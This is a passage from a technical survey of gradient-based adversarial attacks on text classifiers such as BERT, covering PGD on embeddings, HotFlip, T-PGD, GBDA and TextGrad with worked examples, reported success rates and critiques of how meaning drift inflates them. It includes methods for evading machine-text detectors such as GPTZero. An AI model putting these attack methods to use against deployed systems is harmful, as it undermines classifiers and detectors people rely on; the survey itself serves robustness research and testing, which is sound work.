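Above that threshold the guarantee no longer holds, and a small radius may include opposites before it includes synonyms. The vector for *boring* is closer to *exciting* than to *tedious*, as often happens with opposites in ordinary word vectors. With a radius of 1, PGD can reach a point that rounds to *exciting* if the gradient leads that way. The review would then be more favourable, so a model that changed its answer would not be making a mistake.

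Sato and colleagues restricted the changes to directions that lead from each word to nearby real words. In a favourable review, the change that raised the loss led from *better* to *worse*. In another review, the same method replaced *this* with *that* in the phrase "this sorry movie". This switched the model's answer from negative to positive without changing the meaning. Both new words were close neighbours of the originals, so distance could not be used to tell which change preserved the meaning.

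A vector can also be close to a word but affect the model quite differently from that word. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) argues that for any text, there is a continuous prompt that rounds to that text and still performs a given task well, though the text may have nothing to do with the task. Continuous prompts are trained vectors placed in a model's input to make it perform a task. So when PGD finds a nearby vector that changes a model's answer, this is weak evidence that the nearest sentence would change it too.

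Conversely, some harmless edits lie far outside a small ball. Ebrahimi and colleagues, who built HotFlip, examined how single-character edits changed their network's representation of a word. After *local* became *loral*, the most similar word was *moral*, and *local* was not among the closest five, though most readers would recognise the typing error at once.

An attacker who perturbs embeddings can make changes that no text edit could produce. But if the radius around a word's vector is too small to contain any other token, the attacker can't swap that word for another, even harmlessly. Zhu and colleagues' claim that this attacker is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text therefore holds only if the radius is large enough to include the swaps a text attacker would use.

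A given value of $\epsilon$ also doesn't mean the same thing in different models. Multiplying all of a model's embeddings by 10 and dividing the weights that first receive them by 10 would leave its outputs unchanged, but a radius of 1 would then cover only a tenth as much of the distance between any two words.

### HotFlip's shortcut

HotFlip needs no rounding because it only considers swaps to words in the vocabulary. It scores each swap with the estimate given earlier, $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$, where $g$ is the gradient at the original word.

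In the invented vocabulary, let the gradient at *boring* be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The estimated change in loss is then:

- for *parking*, $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.8 \times 2.2 = 2.72$
- for *exciting*, $0.6 \times (-1.2) + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 0.08$
- for *tedious*, $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times (-1.2) = -0.24$

HotFlip would pick *parking* unless a filter on meaning ruled it out. The estimate for *exciting* is suspiciously close to zero, given that replacing *boring* with its opposite in a negative review should raise the loss a great deal.

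The estimate goes wrong because it extends a straight line from a single point, while the loss curves. Suppose the loss along the line from *boring* to *parking* rises by $t - 0.3t^2$ at distance $t$. The slope at the start is 1, so the straight-line estimate is $t$. At a distance of 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 and the true rise is 0.097, an error of about 3%. At 2.72, where *parking* lies, the estimate is 2.72 but the true rise is 0.50, so the estimate is more than five times the true rise. PGD keeps this error small by taking short steps and computing a new gradient after each one, whereas HotFlip has to jump all the way to another token.

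Yuan and colleagues argue that the error can lead to the wrong word as well as the wrong number. The gradient at the original word may point most closely towards one substitute, while taking small steps and recalculating the gradient at each one may lead to a better substitute.

HotFlip recovers some accuracy in its estimates when it changes several tokens, because it computes a new gradient at the altered text after each swap. It then adds up the estimates. With a beam search over 10 versions of the text and three swaps, this takes at most about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Each jump between word vectors is still as long as before, so the new gradients do not remove the error within a single swap.

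The estimate is crude but useful for ranking words. In tests by Xu and colleagues, HotFlip lowered the Yelp classifier's accuracy to 75.3% with a BLEU score of 80.0, far better than rounding. HotFlip took 0.3 seconds per short review and 0.6 seconds per longer review, while TextFooler took 1.0 and 8.0 seconds. TextFooler's versions stayed closer in meaning to the originals, as scored by USE. Hou and colleagues object that HotFlip does not choose well which positions to change. Their own attack uses PGD, but applies it to weights over candidate tokens instead of to the embeddings.

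### Who can give a model vectors

PGD requires white-box access because the attacker has to compute gradients and insert the altered vectors after the step that looks up each token's vector. Researchers have this access to any model they can download, and developers have it to their own models.

Someone who types into a chatbot or sends a message through a spam filter can't change the word vectors directly. The software looks up each embedding in a fixed table, so the model only receives vectors from that table. No sequence of characters could make it receive the vector $(2.66, 1.75)$ from the invented example, because that vector isn't in the table.

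In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow altered embeddings during training to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. They did not present the method as a defence, because the altered vectors match no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. Developers still train models this way. For example, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses FreeLB.

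An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can still use PGD indirectly. Yuan and colleagues run it on their own BERT model, turn the altered vectors into text with the part of BERT that predicts hidden words, and send only the finished sentences to the target.

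## Turning perturbed vectors back into sentences

Rounding each vector to the nearest token fails on recent models too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, took one PGD step of radius 0.1 on the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, and then looked up the token closest to each moved vector. In all six tasks, the closest token was always the original one. They perturb embeddings to train models, so they didn't need new text, but an attacker would have been left with the original text. Larger changes can also fail. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that the nearest tokens are often so far from the optimised vectors that rounding destroys the attack's effect.

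Yuan and colleagues first published Textual PGD (T-PGD) in 2021. To turn the moved vectors into words, it first runs them through several layers of the attacker's own BERT model instead of rounding them.

### Reading words from inside BERT

BERT is a masked language model, and its output layer does the last step of predicting a hidden word. At each position, this layer receives a hidden state, a vector that the earlier layers compute from that position's embedding and the rest of the sentence. It scores every token in the vocabulary and predicts the one with the highest score. The predictions therefore depend on context, whereas rounding treats each vector on its own.

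The scores are $hA^\top + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state, $A$ has one row per token and $b$ is a list of constants. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, their attack changes the phrase "hire good real director" to "hire great real director". Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, the row for *good* is $(1, 0)$, the row for *great* is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and $b$ is zero. A hidden state of $(2, 0)$ scores 2.0 for *good* and 1.6 for *great*. If a change to the embeddings moves the hidden state to $(1.8, 0.7)$, the scores become 1.80 and 1.86, so the output changes from *good* to *great*.

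In training, the output layer only receives hidden states from BERT's last layer, yet it can also decode earlier ones. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, gave BERT film-review sentences with no words hidden and decoded every layer. In most of the models they tested, decoding the middle layers recovered more than 80% of the original tokens. For "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements", layers 8 and 9 of 12 gave the exact sentence. Decoding the embeddings directly gave fragments such as "bittersweettrix lyrical mixfine elements", and the last layer turned *bittersweet* into *sadseet*. Kao and colleagues could not fully explain why the middle layers work so well. They also found that fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) affects only the last few layers.

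An attacker therefore gets a decoder for free, but one that makes some mistakes even when nobody has perturbed the input.

### The search, step by step

The attacker starts by fine-tuning a local BERT for the same task as the target model. For T-PGD, this local model has three parts. The first, $f_0$, looks up the embeddings. The second, $f_1$, runs layers 1 to $m$, and the third, $f_2$, runs the remaining layers and gives the label. PGD looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the local model most wrong about text $x$ with correct label $y$:

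$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_2(f_1(f_0(x) + \delta)),\, y\big)$$

The attack goes as follows:

1. Hide one randomly chosen token, look up the embeddings and add a little random noise.
2. Run the first $m$ layers and decode the hidden states into a sentence.
3. Use USE to score how similar this sentence is to the original. If it is new and more similar than every earlier candidate, send it to the target model.
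4. Stop if the target gives the wrong label, the similarity is above the threshold $\tau$, and the sentence contains no antonym of a word it replaced.
5. Otherwise, run the remaining layers, compute the gradient of the loss, use it to update $\delta$, move the vectors and go back to step 2.

After a set number of steps, the search restarts from the original embeddings with new noise. The attack is decision-based because it gets only final labels from the target model, and it computes all gradients on the local model.

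Hiding a token in step 1 makes the candidates more varied because the decoder fills the gap from context. Without the hidden token, the attack's success rate against BERT on short movie reviews fell from 97.0% to 92.2%.

Step 3 is meant to save queries, but the program presumably applies the rule less strictly than Yuan and colleagues state it. Under the rule as stated, if the decoder returned the original sentence exactly, its similarity would be 1, no later sentence could exceed that, and the attack would never query the target again. Yet in one test the attack averaged 211 queries per text.

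### Why the search continues from the vector

As with rounding, the decoded sentence changes only after small steps add up. Suppose the decoder switches from *good* to *great* at the fourth step, when the vector has moved a distance of 1.2. If *great* does not fool the target, T-PGD takes its fifth step from that point.

T-PGD could instead move the vector to the embedding of *great* and continue from there, but that embedding might be 2.0 away from the start. The jump would discard the exact position reached through four gradient steps, and the loss at the new point might be quite different. T-PGD therefore uses the decoded sentence only to query the target and check similarity, and continues the search from the perturbed vector.

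When a perturbation leaves the ball, ordinary PGD shortens it to fit and then continues along the edge. T-PGD instead re-initialises the perturbation, although Yuan and colleagues still call this step "projection". Their search therefore cannot settle at the edge.

The radius may also limit the attack less than it seems to. The printed algorithm adds each change to vectors that earlier steps have already moved:

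$$e_i = e_{i-1} + \delta_{i-1}, \qquad \delta_i = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\delta_{i-1} + \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

$e_i$ stands for the embeddings at step $i$, $g$ for the gradient and $\alpha$ for the step size. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the gradient keeps the same direction and the initial noise is negligible. Over the first four updates, the length of $\delta$ is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4. Ordinary PGD would have moved the embeddings 0.4 from their original position, but this algorithm adds every $\delta$ to them, which moves them 1.0. With a radius of 0.5, the projection would not yet have changed $\delta$, although the embeddings would be twice that distance from where they began.

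Yuan and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ as a limit around the original embedding, which does not quite match these formulas. The paper does not give the values of $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$, but the code page by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *T-PGD* (2023), refers readers to a notebook for the settings. T-PGD has other safeguards for preserving meaning, so it does not depend on the radius $\epsilon$ for this.

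### What keeps the sentence close to the original

The most important safeguard is an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_1 + \beta L_2$$

$L_1$ is the local model's loss on its task, and $L_2$ measures how badly the output layer reconstructs the original tokens. The attack maximizes $L_1 + \beta L_2$ with a negative $\beta$, to raise $L_1$ while keeping $L_2$ low. With $\beta = -0.5$, for example, a step that raises $L_1$ by 0.4 and $L_2$ by 1.0 lowers the total by 0.1, so the search avoids it. A step that raises $L_1$ by only 0.3 and $L_2$ by 0.2 is better, because it raises the total by 0.2.

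This term penalises any change to the original words, even one that hardly affects the meaning, such as replacing *good* with *great*.

The second safeguard is the choice of layer to decode. Yuan and colleagues found that decoding from later layers gave sentences more similar to the originals but fooled the target less often. For each dataset, they tested the layers on 100 texts, with BERT as the target, and rejected any layer with an average USE similarity below 0.8. From the rest, they chose the layer with the lowest similarity, which should fool the target most often. They chose layer 10 for film reviews, 11 for sentence pairs and 7 for news.

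The similarity threshold then rejects individual sentences that have drifted too far from the original. Antonyms need a separate check because BERT's representations of opposites, like ordinary word vectors, tend to be close together. T-PGD looks up antonyms in WordNet and rejects sentences that contain them.

Many odd sentences pass all of these checks. The published examples all fooled a model called XLNet. In one, "high school film project" became "unique school film project". The new phrase is no longer about a high school, although *unique* is not an antonym of *high*. In another, "the movie bounces all over the map" became "the movie bounce & all over & map". TextFooler would not have changed *the*, because it skips stop words, but T-PGD perturbs and decodes every position. A news item about iTunes lost more of its meaning when "ipod owners can download" became "dar norman can reach".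 The surrounding words still make the topic clear, so a reader could probably label the item correctly.

### Success on short texts

Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, on MNLI, which like SNLI asks how two sentences are related, and on AG News. They drew 1,000 texts from each test set that the target had classified correctly. The targets were BERT and three other language models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. T-PGD saw only the targets' labels, whereas TextFooler also saw their confidence scores. Against BERT, the results were:

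| Texts | T-PGD, success rate | TextFooler, success rate | T-PGD, USE similarity | TextFooler, USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 85.4% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.3% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| AG News | 94.5% | 88.7% | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The local model's similarity to the target can't explain much of the result. Both were BERTs fine-tuned on the same dataset, so the local model's gradients should have been a very good guide. But on SST-2, T-PGD succeeded nearly as often against RoBERTa (94.8%) and ALBERT (93.6%) as against BERT, and slightly more often against XLNet (97.3%). When Yuan and colleagues trained the local model on IMDB or Amazon reviews instead, success against BERT on SST-2 was still 93.3% and 96.4%, respectively.

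T-PGD's advantage in similarity is harder to judge because it uses USE to decide which sentences to send to the target model, and Yuan and colleagues then use USE again to score them. The high scores are therefore partly a result of the selection. TextFooler uses USE mostly as a filter. Human readers gave the correct label to only 68% of T-PGD's SST-2 sentences, compared with 92% of the originals.

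Results on other automatic measures are mixed. On SST-2, T-PGD's changes raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, by 344, compared with 480 for TextFooler's. But they introduced more grammatical errors, an average of 0.62 per text compared with 0.33.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the quality of T-PGD's output increases with the length of the text, but their results support this only for grammar. The altered MNLI and AG News texts had fewer grammatical errors than the originals. For all four targets, similarity to the original was lowest on AG News, which has the longest texts of the three datasets. The choice of layer may explain the low similarity, because they decoded news from layer 7, and earlier layers give less similar sentences.

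All these figures come from a single run and have no error bars. The gap of nearly 12 percentage points on SST-2 is too large to come from the random choice of texts, but differences of a point or two between targets mean little.

### What the gradients and the extra term contribute

To test how much the gradients matter, Yuan and colleagues replaced them with random noise of the same mean and variance. The attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 fell from 97.0% to 47.5%, and the similarity between its sentences and the originals fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

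But 47.5% is high for an undirected attack. Random changes, decoder errors and repeated attempts are enough to flip BERT's answer on nearly half of the reviews. The low similarity suggests that some of those flips may come from real changes in the sentence's meaning.

Removing the reconstruction term had the opposite effect on success:

| Version of T-PGD, against BERT on SST-2 | Success rate | USE similarity | New grammatical errors per text | Rise in perplexity |
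|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 97.0% | 0.92 | 0.62 | 344 |
| Without the reconstruction term | 100% | 0.79 | 1.45 | 876 |

Gaining the last three percentage points of success greatly reduces similarity and fluency. A perfect success rate here mostly means that the attack was allowed to replace the sentence with a different one. As Yuan and colleagues gave the term more weight, success fell throughout, while similarity rose at first and then fell too.

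### Queries, and texts that fool a second model

Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD needed more queries than TextFooler but changed fewer words:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 97.3% | 211 | 14.8% |
| TextFooler | 89.2% | 97 | 20.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 97.3% | 67 | 23.8% |

When Yuan and colleagues limited the search to 500 steps, T-PGD succeeded on 89.3% of the texts with 90 queries, almost the same success rate and number of queries as TextFooler. So T-PGD's higher success rate depends on a longer search. Matching TextFooler is still an achievement for an attack that uses only labels.

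The query count also leaves out most of T-PGD's computation. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the local BERT and a USE score for the decoded sentence, even if that sentence is never sent to the target model. This may not matter to an attacker with a graphics card, since a live service can limit queries but not computation on the attacker's own machine.

Yuan and colleagues also took texts made to fool BERT and tested them on RoBERTa without any further search. T-PGD's texts fooled RoBERTa in 45.3% of cases, compared with 18.0% for TextFooler's. When T-PGD could query RoBERTa during the search, it succeeded in 94.8% of cases. PSO, an attack that gradually improves a group of altered texts, did almost as well as T-PGD in the test without further search, at 44.7%, although it swaps words and uses no gradients.

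High transfer does not always mean that an adversarial text is better. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, every good classifier will change its answer, and the text will appear to transfer perfectly. This is a concern because readers did not always agree with the original labels.

### Longer texts

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tested both attacks on a different task, evading a detector of machine-written text. The texts came from a collection that averages 623 tokens per text, many times the length of an SST-2 sentence. TextFooler did much better on this task, succeeding on 72.3% of the texts while changing 6.3% of the tokens and keeping a USE similarity of 0.93. T-PGD succeeded on 49.9%, changed 38.0% of the tokens and had a similarity of 0.82, though it used about half as many queries (355 against 691). T-PGD also succeeded on 42% of texts against GPTZero, a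 commercial detector, with at most 200 queries per text.

The settings may partly explain this result. Yuan and colleagues picked a new layer to decode for each dataset, and a layer that works for short reviews may work poorly for long articles. The experiment was also designed to show the strengths of another attack, and included T-PGD only for comparison. A version of T-PGD that never queried the detector succeeded more often, on 62.4% of texts, so the rule for choosing which sentences to send to the detector may have lowered the attack's success rate.

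The new attack, Greater-A, still decodes perturbed vectors, but it no longer perturbs every word at once. It perturbs only the embeddings of the tokens that a small network estimates matter most, using a single gradient step on a local model. It takes candidate replacements from the local model's output layer and filters out those with the wrong part of speech. Like TextFooler, it then tries the replacements one position at a time until the detector's output changes. Finally, it restores each original token that it can without making the attack fail, which is the check that TextFooler lacks. Greater-A succeeded on 96.6% of the texts with 63 queries, changed 7.3% of the tokens and had a similarity of 0.95.

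## Optimising over the choice of tokens

T-PGD changes vectors and then finds words for them. Other attacks start with a fixed set of candidate tokens for each position and give each candidate a weight. The weights are continuous, so the attack can adjust them using gradients. It then uses the final weights to pick one token per position. Researchers call this relaxation because it loosens the requirement to choose a single token, allowing a weighted mix during optimisation.

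During the search, the target model receives a weighted average of the candidates' embeddings at each position:

$$e(w) = \sum_j w_j\, e_j$$

In the invented vocabulary of four words, weights of 0.7 for *boring* and 0.3 for *tedious* give the vector (2.36, 0.64). If all the weight is on *tedious*, the model receives the embedding of *tedious*, so a search that ends with all the weight on one token at each position needs no rounding. Like PGD on embeddings, relaxation requires white-box access.

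The gradient for token $j$'s weight is $g \cdot e_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the averaged vector. The difference between the gradients for tokens $a$ and $b$ is $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$, which is HotFlip's estimate. HotFlip switches to the new token in one step, while a relaxed attack can shift a little weight, recompute the gradient and shift more.

### Projecting onto the probability simplex

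The weights at each position must be non-negative and add up to one. The set of all such weights is the probability simplex. For three tokens, it is a triangle with one token at each corner and mixtures everywhere else. A gradient step usually moves the weights off the simplex, so PGD moves them back to the nearest point on it, just as it moves embeddings back into a ball.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof that a simple method finds that point. The method subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining weights add up to one.

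Suppose a step leaves three tokens with weights of (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), which add up to 1.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each would bring the total to 1, but the third weight would be −0.2, so the projection sets it to 0. The other two add up to 1.4. Subtracting 0.2 from each brings their total to 1, so the projected weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0).

Projection therefore discards tokens with low weights, although a later gradient step can bring them back. If one weight exceeds all the others by at least 1, projection leaves only that token. A softmax, which never reduces a weight to exactly zero, would turn the same three numbers into about 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

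In the invented vocabulary, suppose the search starts with all the weight on *boring*, a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and a step size of 0.1. After one step and a projection, *boring* has a weight of 0.86, *parking* has 0.14, and *exciting* and *tedious* have none. The weights keep the search among real tokens, but they don't prevent it from giving weight to an unsuitable one such as *parking*.

### GBDA: a distribution over the whole vocabulary

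*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presented GBDA, an attack that considers every token in the vocabulary at every position. It keeps a table $\Theta$ with a score for each token at each position, and a softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities. A text of 20 tokens needs about 610,000 scores with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is excessive, since most adversarial examples need only a few changes.

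GBDA looks for a distribution from which random draws are likely to fool the model. Drawing a token is an abrupt choice with no useful gradient, so the attack uses a smooth substitute called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}$$

Here $g_j$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the highest noisy score would be the same as sampling from the softmax probabilities. The formula instead spreads the weight over all the tokens. The token with the highest noisy score gets the most, and a lower temperature $T$ gives it a larger share. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1.0 and 0.5, their weights are 62% and 38% at a temperature of 1, and 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 0.1.

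The attack minimises a sum of three terms:

$$\text{margin loss} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \cdot \text{lost fluency} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \cdot (1 - \text{BERTScore})$$

The margin loss reaches zero once a wrong label's raw score exceeds the correct label's by a set amount. The fluency term uses a language model that predicts each token from those before it, and grows when the text is hard to predict. BERTScore uses context-dependent vectors to match each original token with the most similar token in the new text, and gives rare tokens more weight.

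These terms are penalties, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them. GBDA has no similarity threshold like TextFooler's. After 100 optimisation steps, it draws up to 100 complete texts and stops at the first one that the model misclassifies.

GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, with an average USE similarity of 0.82. To compare it with TextFooler, Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on GPT-2 and sent the sampled texts to BERT, which returned only labels. Accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8%, with 107 queries per text and a similarity of 0.69. TextFooler, which also had access to BERT's confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 12.6%, with 357 queries per text and a similarity of 0.57. The query counts exclude GBDA's computation on GPT-2. The full GBDA attack took about 20 seconds per text.

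The fluency penalty has a large effect on the altered text. Without it, a news item about "accession talks with Turkey" became one about "accessrage negotiations". With it, the talks were "with Barcelona", which reads as English but makes no sense because Barcelona is a city.

An adversarial change can also alter the correct label even when the output is fluent. In one sentence pair, the first sentence limits pesticides in water to official values where these exist, and the second contradicts it by denying that any such value exists. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model's answer changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". Guo and colleagues present this as a successful attack, but the new sentence no longer contradicts the first, so the old label is probably wrong. TextFooler could not have made this swap, because *no* is on its list of stop words.

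### Why a good mixture may give a bad sentence

A mixture can affect the model quite differently from any of the tokens in it. In the invented vocabulary, equal weights on *exciting* and *tedious* give the vector (2.0, 0.9), which is almost exactly the embedding of *boring*. The model would therefore respond to the mixture much as it does to *boring*. But the attacker has to choose either *exciting* or *tedious*, and the model's response to the mixture is a poor predictor of its response to either token.

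Another problem is that GBDA draws each token independently, so the tokens may not fit together. Suppose one position has equal weights on *New* and *Los*, and the next has equal weights on *York* and *Angeles*. Half of the draws will be "New Angeles" or "Los York".

GBDA narrows the gap by sampling another text when one fails. A lower temperature would also help, since it makes the mixtures in the search more like single tokens. But a softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one token hardly responds to small changes in the scores. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, ran into this problem when relaxing the input of FinBERT, a model that classifies financial news by sentiment. With 99.994% of the weight on the original token, the gradient through the softmax was vanishingly small. For one experiment they had to lower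 the original token's share to 42%, which is far from real text. An attack that adjusts the weights directly and projects them avoids this particular problem.

Another remedy is to penalise weights that are spread over many tokens. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) does this with mixtures of a word's permitted substitutes. These mixtures fill the convex hull of the substitutes, the region their embeddings enclose. If the only substitutes were *boring* and *tedious*, the region would be the straight line between them, and optimisation could not reach *parking*. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) draws random mixtures from the hull of a word's synonyms and controls how far they are likely to lie from the real words. Both methods use the mixtures to train more robust models, so neither has to choose a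 final token.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also measured how much a continuous model can overstate an attack. They took 185 financial sentences that FinBERT classified correctly, with a median of 35 generated paraphrases each, and assumed that the paraphrases' effects on FinBERT could be combined freely. At the largest permitted change in meaning, as scored by a separate model, the calculation predicted that 97% of the sentences were vulnerable, but only 39% had an actual paraphrase that changed FinBERT's answer.

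Part of this difference arises because the calculation assumes that effects grow linearly. The rest comes from having too few paraphrases. The share was 11% with four paraphrases per sentence and 31% with 25. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari conclude that a successful search proves a model vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it is robust. Their index of vulnerability ranked sentences well, even though it exaggerated how easy they were to attack.

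### TextGrad: choosing where to edit as well as what to write

TextGrad, the attack by Hou and colleagues, applies PGD to two kinds of weights. Each position $i$ has a weight $z_i$ between 0 and 1 for whether to edit it, and each candidate token $j$ at that position has a weight $u_{ij}$ for whether to use it. The candidate weights at each position are non-negative and sum to 1. The edit weights sum to at most $k$, the number of tokens the attack may change.

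The projection for the edit weights makes positions compete for edits, much as the projection for tokens makes tokens compete for a position. If a step gives three positions weights of (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) and only one edit is allowed, projection subtracts 0.3 from each and sets the negative result to zero, which leaves (0.6, 0.4, 0).

TextGrad also handles the gap between mixtures and sentences differently from GBDA. It treats the weights as probabilities and draws 20 complete texts at every step, so the model always receives real tokens. It then updates the weights using the average of the gradients at these texts. Each gradient is still a straight-line estimate like HotFlip's, but averaging over many texts and repeating the process makes the search depend less on any one estimate.

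The loss has two parts. The first is the amount by which the original label's raw score exceeds the highest raw score of any other label, or zero if it does not. If those scores are 2.0 and 0.5, this part is 1.5. Once the attack succeeds, this part stays at zero and the search can focus on improving fluency. The second part uses a masked language model to measure how much harder each replacement is to predict than the original token. It measures each replacement separately and adds up the differences, so it may not penalise two replacements that are each fine but clash with each other.

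After 20 steps, TextGrad draws another 20 texts and keeps the successful text with the lowest perplexity. If none succeeds, it restarts from new weights, up to ten times.

Hou and colleagues tested what the draws and restarts contribute. Against BERT on SST-2, removing the restarts lowered the success rate from 93.5% to 90.3%, and also removing the draws during the search lowered it to 78.3%. On AG News, the rate fell from 74.5% to 68.9% and then to 54.2%. Testing real sentences throughout the search evidently matters more than restarting after a failure.

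### TextGrad against TextFooler

Hou and colleagues compared the attacks on film reviews, news items and three sets of text pairs (MNLI, RTE and QNLI). TextFooler could change at most 25% of the words, and TextGrad could change the same number of tokens. They also ran a greedy search that ranks words first, as TextFooler does, but uses TextGrad's candidates. Against BERT, the results were:

| Texts | TextFooler, success rate | Greedy search with TextGrad's candidates | TextGrad, success rate | TextFooler, perplexity | TextGrad, perplexity |
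|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% | 431 | 266 |
| MNLI | 74.8% | 88.2% | 94.1% | 320 | 193 |
| RTE | 59.6% | 60.7% | 71.9% | 402 | 203 |
| QNLI | 53.6% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 400 | 298 |
| AG News | 59.4% | 60.4% | 74.5% | 487 | 303 |

TextGrad's advantage over TextFooler comes from its candidates and its gradient search, in proportions that vary by dataset. On MNLI and QNLI, using TextGrad's candidates in the greedy search produces most of the gain. On RTE and AG News, the candidates make almost no difference, and nearly all of the gain comes from the gradient search.

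TextGrad's advantage was larger against other models. On SST-2, it succeeded on 96.5% of reviews against RoBERTa and 93.5% against ALBERT, compared with 69.4% and 69.8% for TextFooler.

Choosing positions and tokens together helped most when few edits were allowed. When an attack could change at most 5% of the words (one word in a 20-word review), TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of the SST-2 reviews, the greedy search with the same candidates on 18.0%, and TextFooler on 14.6%.

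TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per review, compared with 1.0 for TextFooler and 11.4 for GBDA. Because TextGrad needs gradients, the comparison is more relevant to testing one's own model than to attacks on somebody else's.

TextGrad scores better on perplexity for a reason similar to the one that raised T-PGD's similarity scores. It uses GPT-2 to choose its most fluent text, and Hou and colleagues then measured perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2. TextFooler does not select for perplexity, but it does use a USE filter to check the meaning of the whole sentence, which TextGrad lacks.

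That omission may explain why readers often didn't give the altered texts their original labels. Hou and colleagues took 100 SST-2 reviews that both TextGrad and another attack, BAE-R, had altered successfully, and asked four people to label the sentiment of the altered versions. On average, they gave the original label to only 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE-R's.

SST-2 has only two labels, so in the other 56.5% of cases the readers gave the same answer as the supposedly fooled model. If the sample is typical, the success rate falls from 93.5% to about 41% when only texts that keep their label are counted. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) cite the 56.5% in *Robustness in Both Domains* as the share of attacks that changed the meaning, which is partly why they chose to work with character edits. The true share is probably higher, since the readers judged only whether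 each review was favourable.

Of the texts that TextGrad made to fool BERT, 64.9% also fooled RoBERTa, compared with 37.8% for TextFooler. As with T-PGD, some of this transfer may come from reviews whose correct label had changed.

### Which tokens may enter

GBDA allows any token in the vocabulary and depends on its penalties to keep the text fluent and similar to the original. TextGrad allows only a masked language model's top suggestions for each position, and it edits only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It also excludes stop words, pieces of words and any antonyms listed in WordNet. These rules keep out "accessrage", but a word that fits the sentence can still change its meaning. The two training methods that mix a word's synonyms are stricter. The Dirichlet method, for example, takes its synonyms from the eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. Such a list protects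 the meaning better but leaves the attack fewer options.

Without such a list or any penalties, the search may choose any string of tokens that has the desired effect, even one that neither resembles the original nor reads as language. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) extended PGD over relaxed tokens to generative models and found that it can be as effective as a search over discrete tokens while needing much less computation.

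Later papers keep GBDA's penalties or replace its relaxation. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the Gumbel-softmax, a fluency penalty and BERTScore to alter questions about pictures. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a network to propose tokens and rewards it when the target model's confidence falls and USE similarity stays high. It calculates the reward from complete altered texts, so it needs no gradients from the target and has no mixture of tokens to convert back into words.

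GBDA did badly in a test with strict rules about meaning. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) altered questions for models that mark the part of a picture a question refers to. An attack succeeded if the overlap between the marked area and the correct one fell by at least 5% and the new question passed as a valid paraphrase. On one of their two datasets, GBDA succeeded on between 2% and 11% of the questions, depending on the model. Asking a language model to paraphrase the question, without any search, succeeded on 21% to 31%.

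Their own attack, SPARTA, succeeded on 29% to 53%. It turns the whole question into one vector, tries nearby vectors, and uses a decoder to write each as a new question. It then moves towards the vectors that do the most damage, with a penalty for straying from the original. SPARTA can therefore reorder or rebuild a sentence, whereas GBDA can only replace tokens one for one. That restriction probably hurt GBDA, as did its use on a task it wasn't designed for.

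The reported success rates are probably too high for all three methods, because the automatic judge that checked the paraphrases accepted many invalid ones. Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs themselves and found that only 67% of the paraphrases it had accepted were valid.

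## Automatic filters for meaning and grammar

An attack may try hundreds of altered versions of one text, too many for anyone to read, so automatic filters check whether each version keeps the original's meaning and grammar. The filters' mistakes matter more in an attack than in most uses of language software, because the search keeps trying candidates until one fools the target model and passes the filters. TextAttack's *The importance of constraints* warns that an attack that looks very powerful "may just be generating nonsense".

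### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues illustrate their four requirements, which they call constraints, with ways of spoiling a line by Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

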